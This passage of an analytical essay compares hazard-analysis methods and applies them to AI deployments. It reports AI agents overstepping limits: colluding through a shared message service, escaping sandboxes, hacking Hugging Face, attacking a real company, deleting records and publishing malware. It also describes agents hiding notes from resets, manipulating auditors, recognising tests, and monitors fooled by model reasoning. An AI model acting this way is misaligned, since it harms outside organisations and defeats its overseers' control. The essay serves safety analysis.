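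This result is weaker than it looks because Koivisto doesn't say how many scenarios STPA added, or whether the analyst had already studied the existing model, which would have made its contents much easier to find. Koivisto also concludes that the benefits for the plant's risk model were too small to justify using STPA there. The system is simple and manually operated, though, so STPA might be more useful on one with more software. The power company Fortum funded the thesis behind the paper.

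Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, report more causal scenarios from STPA than from FMEA for a radiotherapy machine. They identified 99 unsafe commands and then looked for their causes. For example, an operator might start treatment on the wrong patient because the intercom is connected to another room, or because the patient answers to a similar-sounding name. They sorted the causes into categories that specialists had already agreed on for reporting radiotherapy incidents, which is a more independent basis for comparison than categories invented for one study. However, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the earlier FMEA research they cite concentrated on human factors. If an FMEA has a narrower scope, STPA will find more because its analysts looked at more.

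The best figures on effort come from *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups, which wrote safety requirements for the software in automatic train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system.

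| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA but produced 36 per cent more requirements, so it took slightly less time per requirement. The groups had two hours for each task, so those using STPA may have run out of time. There were only nine analyses, and writing safety requirements suited STPA better than it suited fault tree analysis.

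The experiment doesn't show whether the methods found different requirements. The shares in the second column add up to exactly 100 per cent, but they would add up to more if two groups had written the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. It is hard to believe that three groups analysing the same train door never wrote the same requirement, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner probably added the lists together without removing duplicates.

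*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) found less difference between STPA and HAZOP. The system was a fleet of driverless vehicles that move containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams agreed on a common description of the system, exchanged some ideas at the start, and took a similar amount of time.

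The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, especially commands that came late or in the wrong order, because the HAZOP guide words resemble STPA's categories of unsafe command. Heikkilä and colleagues give no counts, so readers can't tell how similar the lists were. They think STPA has an advantage when the intended operation is itself unsafe. However, they found that STPA required all participants to know much more about the method, while people new to HAZOP could rely on an experienced leader.

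Together, these studies give some support to the view that STPA covers most of what older methods find, but not to the claims that it always finds everything or costs much less.

### What a longer list is worth

The largest differences between methods come from three oil and gas facilities. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared HAZOP with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). Before the PFFM meeting, someone follows the flow of material through the drawings and writes down what could go wrong at each component, including operator errors. The team then works out the consequences and safeguards, and adds any missing causes. MacGregor heads an engineering firm, leads hazard reviews and has promoted PFFM in trade journals, so he has an interest in the result.

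| Facility | Causes from HAZOP | Causes from PFFM | HAZOP as a share of PFFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 58 | 93 | 62% (printed as 63%) |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 | 56% |
| Coking unit | 688 | 1,470 | 47% |

For the first two facilities, MacGregor compared what a HAZOP team raised in a meeting with a PFFM worksheet filled in from the drawings, without a PFFM meeting. The HAZOP lists contained some causes that the worksheets did not. At the heavy oil facility there were five, about the location of equipment, special maintenance problems and how often workers clean the pipes with devices called pigs. Only operating or maintenance staff could have supplied these. At the gas well, the HAZOP team raised forest fires and hailstorms, and noticed that the methanol injection points lacked a standard fitting.

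The HAZOP teams often overlooked a total loss of electricity or compressed air. They had considered the failure of each pump and valve separately and assumed that this covered a power failure. But a power failure can stop several pumps at once, much as the shared sensor disabled both of the storage tank's safeguards. At the coking unit, the HAZOP team also assumed that the drawings showed the actual positions of valves. PFFM includes a check at the plant, which would be just as useful in a HAZOP.

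MacGregor suggests that the HAZOP team at the heavy oil facility was tired or running out of time, which may explain part of the gap. The team listed 96 and 115 per cent as many causes as the PFFM worksheet in the first two sections of the plant, but 39 and 20 per cent as many in the last two. There was no similar decline at the gas well. MacGregor also blames some omissions on teams that took shortcuts, such as not considering fires. To that extent, he is comparing a well-prepared PFFM with a rushed HAZOP.

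Two teams with only one member in common each did a complete review of the coking unit. MacGregor found 1,024 causes only in the PFFM review and 95 only in the HAZOP review. These counts don't measure severity, but the paper also reports that the PFFM-only causes led to 111 recommendations and the HAZOP-only causes to 27. A HAZOP-only cause was therefore more likely to lead to a recommendation, at 28 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

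That comparison may be unfair to PFFM. The HAZOP came first, and the company had carried out at least five of its recommendations before the PFFM review. The PFFM team also combined many separate valve changes into one recommendation. But a safety manager should care more about the number of useful recommendations than the number of causes, and the paper doesn't rate how useful the recommendations were.

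Predicting accidents from a count of causes also requires further assumptions. MacGregor estimates that the HAZOPs one person leads in a year could miss 32.5 serious incidents. To get this figure, he assumes that 10 per cent of the missed causes could release hazardous material, and that 10 per cent of those lack adequate safeguards. If each share were 3 per cent, the estimate would be about three.

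The coking unit's HAZOP took 12 days of meetings. MacGregor estimates that PFFM took 10.1 days to cover the same equipment, but this excludes the time spent filling in the worksheets beforehand. A fair comparison would include that time, just as a comparison with a pre-mortem should include the time people spend reading about the plan.

### What remains open for pre-mortems, red teams and registers

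These results suggest that many of the differences between hazard lists come from who took part and what information they had. Maintenance staff knew about problems that no drawing showed, and a visit to the plant revealed valves in the wrong position. If that is right, a pre-mortem will probably add little when the same engineers hold it after a HAZOP and use the same drawings. It should add more if the company invites an operator, a technician and someone from the team that will respond to an accident. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions.

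There is better reason to doubt that a pre-mortem could replace a HAZOP. The coking unit's HAZOP recorded 688 causes, while the longest list from a pre-mortem at the Savannah River Site had 60 risks. Causes and risks aren't equivalent, but a team in a three-hour session can't consider every valve in a refinery unit one at a time. HAZOP guide words, however, don't prompt a team to consider problems such as a librarian making a tablet sound difficult to use.

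It is harder to predict whether the extra findings would be load-bearing. In the Michigan Tech experiments, the pre-mortem and the worst-case method produced different kinds of reasons, but the experiments did not include a hazard analysis. A trial should also vary the order of the methods or use separate teams, whereas the Savannah River contractors always held the pre-mortem first.

A large company could run such a trial without waiting for accidents by measuring changes to designs, the third level of evidence. After each ordinary HAZOP, it would choose at random between a half-day pre-mortem and another half-day of HAZOP, either one with people who had not attended the original meetings. It would then count the design changes that engineers accepted. Suppose the pre-mortems led to three accepted changes on average and the extra HAZOP sessions to two. If the counts varied no more than chance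 would produce, the company would need about 40 sessions of each type for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of work, but detecting a difference in accidents would take thousands of projects. The company could test a red team in the same way, with the same number of person-hours.

An assumption register needs a different test because much of its value should come later, when somebody changes the system. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same hazard analysis but give only one group the register. They would then describe a modification that makes an old assumption false and record how many people in each group noticed.

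### What each method tends to find and miss

In the table, "measured" means a study counted the result, "cases" means the result comes from accounts of particular reviews or accidents, and "reasoned" means it follows from how the method works. Measured results can still be weak, since several come from students or a single plant. None of the entries for pre-mortems, red teams or registers comes from a comparison with a hazard analysis.

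| Method | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that lead to a known event (reasoned) | Software safety requirements, with about half as many as STPA in the student experiment (measured) |
| FMEA | Failures of single components, such as the brake-switching faults (cases) | Accidents that need several failures at once (reasoned) |
| HAZOP | Departures from intended operation, and local problems known to operating staff (cases) | Operators' mistakes, when the team has no operating procedures (measured) |
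| STPA | Software safety requirements, with more than FMEA or fault trees in the student experiment (measured) | Commands and feedback that are not on the control diagram (reasoned) |
| Pre-mortem | Risks to the project and assumptions about its users (cases) | Causes that nobody in the room can imagine (reasoned) |
| Red team | Preventable errors across a programme, when the team has wide access (cases) | Problems hidden by a belief it shares with the project, such as trust in an inherited design (cases) |
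| Assumption register | Implicit assumptions that somebody infers from the plan (cases) | Assumptions that nobody has noticed (reasoned) |
| Defeaters in a safety case | Relevant doubts, with 102 of the 108 known at CERN (measured) | Doubts that the authors and the reviewers both overlook (reasoned) |

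## Using the methods on AI deployments

Engineers developed most of these methods for plants, vehicles and aircraft, which they could describe in detail and which usually changed only when the engineers changed them. AI deployments are harder to describe and change more often. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that writes software, runs commands and submits changes to a company's code. The company may not know how the model's developer trained it, the developer may replace it every few months, and staff may start using it for work nobody planned.

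### Four conditions for using the methods

HAZOP and FMEA teams need a description of what the system is supposed to do, because they look for departures from it. For a coding agent, the company can write down which files it may change, which commands it may run and who has to approve its work. A HAZOP team could apply guide words to these rules and ask what happens if approvals come late or the agent submits more changes than usual. But nobody can write down the correct answer to every request, so guide words are of little use for checking the code the agent writes.

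The company can at least decide how good the code has to be. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, attribute many harms to a gap between the performance a task requires and what a model can realistically achieve. A transcript with a few errors is still useful for voicemail, for example, but not for court proceedings. They studied 774 AI applications, including 261 cases of harm, and drew up seven matrices for finding such gaps before anyone builds the product. They then tried the approach themselves on six case studies, which doesn't show whether it would help product teams find gaps they would otherwise miss.

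The methods also need a reasonably stable system, because a fault tree or test result describes the system on a particular date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, includes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". This is very demanding, since nobody knows everything a new model can do when it arrives. A more practical rule is to reopen the analysis whenever someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools, its permissions or its users. The company's contract with the developer should also require notice of changes to the model.

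Red teams and independent reviewers need access to evidence. The company deploying the model can show them its logs and let them interview its staff, but only the developer can explain how it trained the model. Developers don't currently provide a safety case for the model itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, say that customers would benefit from one, which they could use as a component of their own safety cases.

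Finally, analysts need an accident record to write checklists and estimate failure rates. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) collected 346 reported AI incidents from May 2023 to October 2024, and another 1,688 from the following 20 months. Autonomous agents made up 1 per cent of the new AI products in its collection in the first period and 18 per cent in the second. A checklist based on the older incidents would therefore probably contain little about coding agents. Incident reports also don't show how often people used similar systems without trouble, so an analyst can't use them to calculate a failure rate for a fault tree.

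Pre-mortems and assumption registers are the easiest methods to use under these conditions. A pre-mortem needs only a rough plan and the people who will work with the agent, and a register needs no accident data.

### Why model red-teaming leaves premises untested

Suppose model red-teamers spend a week trying to get the coding agent to hide a security flaw in its work. They find three prompts that succeed, and the developer retrains the model until all three fail. The model is now safer, but the company's risk review also makes two assumptions that prompting the model can't test: that staff read the agent's changes carefully, and that someone will switch it off if it misbehaves.

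If the testers find nothing, reviewers can conclude that the agent is safe only by making further assumptions. One is that the testers were skilled enough to find a problem, and another is that they gave the model the same tools it has in service. Reviewers also have to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. It may not if it can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Running more prompts would add little evidence if the model recognised them all as tests.

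Testers can challenge more premises if they attack the whole deployment. They might submit a flawed change under the agent's name late on a Friday and see who approves it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also recommends that developers bring in outside "safety-case red-teamers" to look for flaws in the argument that a system is safe. A company may need different people for this than for attacking a model, because it requires the ability to read a safety case and question the people who wrote it, rather than skill at writing prompts.

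### STPA on AI agents

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a scenario from a published safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI company uses a language model as an agent in its own research. The danger is that the agent secretly sends the company's code to outsiders. The safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that checks the agent's work, a human auditor who inspects anything suspicious, and software that resets the agent's memory between tasks.

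Mylius started with six possible losses and 18 hazards, concentrated on one of each, and worked out detailed scenarios for four unsafe commands:

| What goes wrong | How it could happen | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The team in charge of the safeguards shuts the agent down too late. | Managers want to finish important research and settle for closer monitoring. | Security staff have the authority to stop the agent. |
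| The agent keeps its memory after a reset. | The reset software has a bug, and nothing checks that the reset worked. | A reset erases everything. |
| The auditor approves malicious code. | The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it. | The auditor can resist manipulation. |
| The agent carries information from one task to the next. | It hides notes in small changes to files it is allowed to edit. | The agent uses files only for its task. |

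Of these, only the reset bug is an ordinary component failure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise warns that an AI system can cause a loss even when every part of a control loop works properly. A safety case could describe the auditor's task, training and workload in detail without stating its assumption that the auditor will resist persuasion by the agent.

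Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He didn't test this, because nobody analysed the same scenario with another method, and the original sketch wasn't meant to be complete. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A pre-mortem with people who had worked to a tight deadline might well have identified the delayed shutdown. The study is better evidence that an analyst can draw a useful control diagram of an AI deployment without understanding the model's internal workings.

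Mylius argues that companies in a hurry to release new models can still make time for STPA, because they can begin with their worst hazards and reuse much of the analysis later. He cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight and did not concern AI, but the pilot took little staff time for a large company. The developer of a coding agent's model might release a new version within five months, so the team would have to keep updating one analysis instead of starting again each time.

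Language models could do part of this work, because STPA divides the analysis into small, documented steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the on-call engineer. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, reports emailed with errors in them, and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. A company that automates its hazard analysis will therefore need to check the tool's assumptions as well.

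### Confidence and understanding in AI safety cases

A more basic criticism is that AI companies are unlikely to produce a safety case that gives high assurance. Greenblatt, whom Mylius cites, thinks so because it is so hard to secure a model and to rule out scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Mylius answers that knowing how a deployment could fail improves the risk assessment even if the company goes ahead without such a case.

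The arithmetic in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supports the critics. It concerns the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to help attackers. The researchers took a small part of the argument, with seven components that all had to be true. For 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component:

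0.993⁷ = 0.95

They expect this to be very hard to justify, especially for components that depend on uncertain future events. A complete safety case would have more components, so each would need even higher confidence. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that nothing else supports the conclusion. A second line of argument that did not rely on the same premises would make the target easier to reach.

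Barrett and colleagues are more concerned about whether the person approving a system understands the safety case. Reviewers are under pressure to work quickly, and AI tools can now produce a document that looks coherent even if nobody understands it. Barrett and colleagues used the example of a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write the robots' software. They examined the risk of the agent scheming.

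Under this method, the decision-maker has to show that they understand the decision, how it is framed, the system in its surroundings, and the safety argument. They have to explain each one, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters, which adds gaps in their own knowledge to the usual list of assumptions about the system.

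The team also looks for simplifications in the argument and asks whether each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, "staff read every change" might be true enough for a tool that formats documents, but not for software that moves a robot arm.

The method led to changes in the fictional company's safety case. Barrett and colleagues withdrew an inherited justification for the oversight of code. They also raised three problems with the timing of the claim about taking the agent down: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the agent's capabilities while the claim is supposed to hold, and code already in shipped products. A real company should ask about all three. But the same researchers developed the method, applied it and judged the results, and they have not yet tried their tests of understanding on decision-makers.

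### Tools for imagining harms

Reading a story in which an AI product hurts someone is somewhat like a pre-mortem, because the failure has already happened and the reader thinks about how. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to fill in a form about an AI system's possible benefits and harms. One group did this with no preparation, another first read short AI-generated stories about benefits and harms, and a third read the stories and also discussed them with simulated experts.

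The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm and measured how evenly they were spread, using Shannon entropy. If p is the share of answers in each type, then:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is zero if every answer belongs to one type, and about 4.1 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17 types. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same H.

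| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 |

Of the answers given without stories, 79 per cent were about damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, or loss of privacy. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms or political and civic harms.

These results don't show that the additional harms were likely or serious. A group that named one far-fetched harm of each type would get the highest score. Some participants may have repeated harms from the stories or from the simulated experts. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately about which type each belonged to. Most participants had technical backgrounds, so patients or nurses might have responded differently.

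Tang and colleagues instead used records of real incidents. The user describes a product, and the software ranks past incidents by relevance and suggests how something similar could happen again. For a digital wallet, it recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A team that searched only for incidents involving wallets would have missed this one.

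GPT-4o judged the software's recommendation better than a simple text search's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86 per cent), but the same language model had also scored the examples used to train the software. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons as well and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them. In a separate study, 21 people wrote a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the system, and could then revise the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the plan twice.

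The participants' criticisms may be more useful than their ratings. The software originally compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the technology and the type of user. After the study, Tang and colleagues added 13 more, including existing safeguards and the vulnerable groups affected. Using only the original eight in effect meant assuming that an incident was equally relevant to two similar products, even if only one had a human checking its output.

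In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali start from possible causes of harm. They describe a bias in a medical or hiring system, such as training data that underrepresents some groups, and ask people and a language model which harms it could cause. The answers varied with the setting and the role of the people affected. These answers are opinions about what could happen, so researchers would need records of real cases to tell which were right.

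A team could use any of these tools to prepare for a pre-mortem. The studies measured the range of harms, the relevance of incidents and people's opinions, so they provide no evidence at the third level, a changed design or decision.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has let outsiders examine its arguments in more detail. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company assessed whether its deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Alongside the report, it published an internal review and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

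For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company whether it could confirm each one and why. One assumption was that nobody had directly trained the models' written reasoning to look harmless. Claude Opus 4, the main model in Anthropic's report, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on monitoring this text. If training had penalised the model for writing about deception, the model might have learned to leave such thoughts out, so reasoning that looked harmless would be weak evidence of safety.

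Anthropic first replied that there had been only a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The checklist exposed a mistaken belief inside the company that had trained the model, which a yes-or-no question would not have revealed.

Between an earlier version of METR's review and the final one, the number of minor issues fell from 17 to 9 and significant issues from 6 to 3. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than the difference between the totals. METR agreed that the risk was very low. It was less able to check the company's answers independently, because it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

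METR challenged different premises when it examined Anthropic's case for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the main ones were:

| Premise | METR's objection |
|---|---|
| The model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. | It may recognise the tests, and they had already missed some less serious misbehaviour. |
| Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the earlier model's behaviour to be reassuring. | The changes in scale and training may be too large. |
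| Staff would notice if the model had become capable enough to be dangerous. | A small staff survey would not reliably detect this. |
| No other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. | This was missing from Anthropic's list of load-bearing claims. |

The claim about other developers is an unstated assumption in the strict sense. Anthropic had listed the claims that would determine whether its assessment applied to future models, and METR noticed that this one was missing. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity to sabotage that developer's research. METR thought Anthropic's case against this type of sabotage would be substantially weaker if the claim were false.

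Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of its answers led METR to drop or soften an objection. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report and expected the public one to be updated to match the content of the later one. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone reviewing the case before the release would not have had that evidence, and so would have had less reason to agree.

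METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the staff survey more closely. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 per cent.

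Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who had underestimated the model by misreading the question would not have had the same chance to change their answer.

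METR also questioned the premise that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. It thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument. It also pointed out that a model that couldn't fully automate AI research might still speed it up enough to be dangerous. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests.

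These reviews are good evidence at the second level, since experts outside the company found important weaknesses. Most of the recorded changes are to the text of the reports. The closest to a design change is that Anthropic suggested steps towards reducing the training pressure on future models' reasoning. METR's independence was also limited, because it could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for the computing power behind each model, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review of automated research. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

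### A register for a coding agent

A developer's risk report can't cover every customer's assumptions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't cover them either. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", not to AI systems. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter mainly addresses four legal duties: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping models secure. None of the four refers to assumptions. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, which would test some assumptions. A company that uses a coding agent built on another firm's model still needs its own assumption register.

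Suppose the agent submits 200 changes a day, and the company's risk review says that "staff check every change". Two people each spend six hours a day on this work:

2 × 6 × 60 / 200 = 3.6 minutes per change

The company has therefore assumed that 3.6 minutes is enough to notice a harmful change. That may be plenty for a spelling correction but far too little for a new login system. If both people have to approve every change, each has only 1.8 minutes per change.

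To see whether the assumption is load-bearing, suppose that one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, so the agent produces one every five working days. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of these flaws let one through about every 50 working days, while reviewers who catch only 30 per cent let one through about every seven. Automated tests could catch some of the rest, but if the agent also wrote the tests, it could make the same mistake in both the code and the test, much as the tank's controller and trip rely on the same sensor.

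If the company's engineers think a proper check takes at least ten minutes on average, the register entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | Reviewers notice at least 90 per cent of serious flaws. |
| Where the company uses it | In the claim that human review makes the agent safe to use |
| Effect if false | At 30 per cent, a serious flaw gets through every seven working days instead of every 50. The premise is load-bearing. |
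| Grounds | The written procedure. Nobody has measured how many flaws reviewers catch. |
| Test | Plant 20 known flaws over a month without telling reviewers where they are, and remove any they miss before release. |
| Signpost | The average review time falls below ten minutes per change. |
| Shaping action | Limit the agent to 72 changes a day, which allows ten minutes for each. |
| Hedging action | Release changes gradually and keep a quick way to undo them. |
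| Owner | The head of software engineering, by name |
| Next review | In three months, or when the model, its tools or the number of changes alters |
| Status | Untested. The average is 3.6 minutes, so the company has already passed the signpost. |

The planted flaws would give a rough answer fairly quickly. If the reviewers found 12 of the 20, their true success rate for flaws of that type would probably be between 36 and 81 per cent, which is too low to support the premise. A good result would be less conclusive if the reviewers knew about the test and worked more carefully that month.

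The company might prefer to keep all 200 changes and check only the riskiest. If 40 of them affect passwords, payments or permissions, the two reviewers could spend 18 minutes on each. But no human would check the other 160, and the company would be assuming that it had sorted the changes correctly. That assumption needs its own entry in the register, and the agent shouldn't do the sorting. The hedging action is also incomplete, because undoing a change in the company's own code doesn't remove it from products that customers already have.

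Several other premises need an owner and a signpost:

| Premise | Signpost | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one the company tested. | The developer announces a new version, or the agent's results change on a fixed set of tasks. | The engineer who runs the agent |
| The agent keeps no information between tasks. | Small edits appear in files that have nothing to do with the task. | The security engineer |
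| The agent's written reasoning reflects what it does. | An investigation finds an important action that the reasoning did not mention. | The head of AI safety |
| Someone will stop the agent in time. | A practice shutdown takes longer than planned, or a manager overrules the security team. | The chief technology officer |

Each owner needs the authority to act when a signpost appears. In Mylius's shutdown scenario, the security staff detected the problem but could not overrule the managers who wanted to finish the research. The chief technology officer therefore owns the shutdown entry and should give the security engineer written permission to stop the agent without asking first.

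## Assumptions that failed in AI test incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The developers wanted to measure how well the models could attack software, so they had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. They relied instead on a sandbox, a computing environment that should give a model no way to affect anything outside it. An error in almost any assumption about the sandbox could therefore let a model reach outside systems.

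### The July attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of servers. At the time, they were attempting ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking exercises.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

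Like the storage tank's controller and trip, the agents were not independent. Each had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared a service where agents left messages for one another. In an invented example, each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If the agents really are isolated, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one escapes, but on average only 1.2 do. If the first to find a way out can tell the rest, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 1,200 escape, and the average rises to about 840. Reviewers who considered one agent at a time would miss the risk of all of them escaping together.

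OpenAI had anticipated that an agent might try to reach outside systems, and had built controls to prevent it. It assumed that blocking direct connections was enough, but this assumption failed because agents could use services that had their own connections. OpenAI now plans to test supporting services as well as individual controls, which implies that its earlier tests were narrower.

The exercises themselves rested on the premise that they had solutions. ExploitGym's creators have said that some may be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. This set accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

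(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) = 47

Some of the 198 may be merely very hard, but OpenAI still calls them a significant factor in why the agents probed their sandboxes.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly sought information about the automatic scorer, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. Keeping the solutions off the internet would remove the reason for the attack if OpenAI's account is right, but not if Wijk and colleagues' account is.

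### Warnings before the attack

Some OpenAI staff had evidence against these premises weeks earlier. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

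On 4 July the shared service broke down, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. The partial fix had left the underlying problem in place, as had happened at the Danish distillation unit.

OpenAI had the information, but by its account the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were. An assumption register might have helped more than another search for hazards. If "agents cannot communicate with one another" had been an entry with a named owner, the observation in May would have been a signpost that the assumption had failed, and the owner would have had a reason to stop the next test.

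OpenAI was also slow to recognize its part in the attack. After Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July.

The history of these warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not check the claims in its report. However, most of the details are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe.

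### Anthropic's open test environments

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. In one incident, 15 outside systems installed a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

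The instructions to the model stated the premise that the environment had no internet access. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and says it needed others, including a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. Before each run, somebody could have tested the premise in minutes by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment, without having to imagine what a model might do with the connection.

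In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It was also using its models to probe its own sandboxes. Anthropic later wrote that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The engineers were unlikely to find a fault outside the area they had chosen to examine, like analysts who draw a fault tree's boundary too narrowly. Anthropic's bioweapon filters had a similar gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these conversations for eleven months.

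Anthropic also made an assumption about where to look for incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed others in which Claude had access. In August, it found a fourth incident, dating from January, among the missed transcripts. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no more cases of similar severity.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar notes that the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case, which went unnoticed for about seven months, supports that criticism.

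In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

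A monitor is not an independent safeguard if it relies on the model's description of the environment. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the attack.

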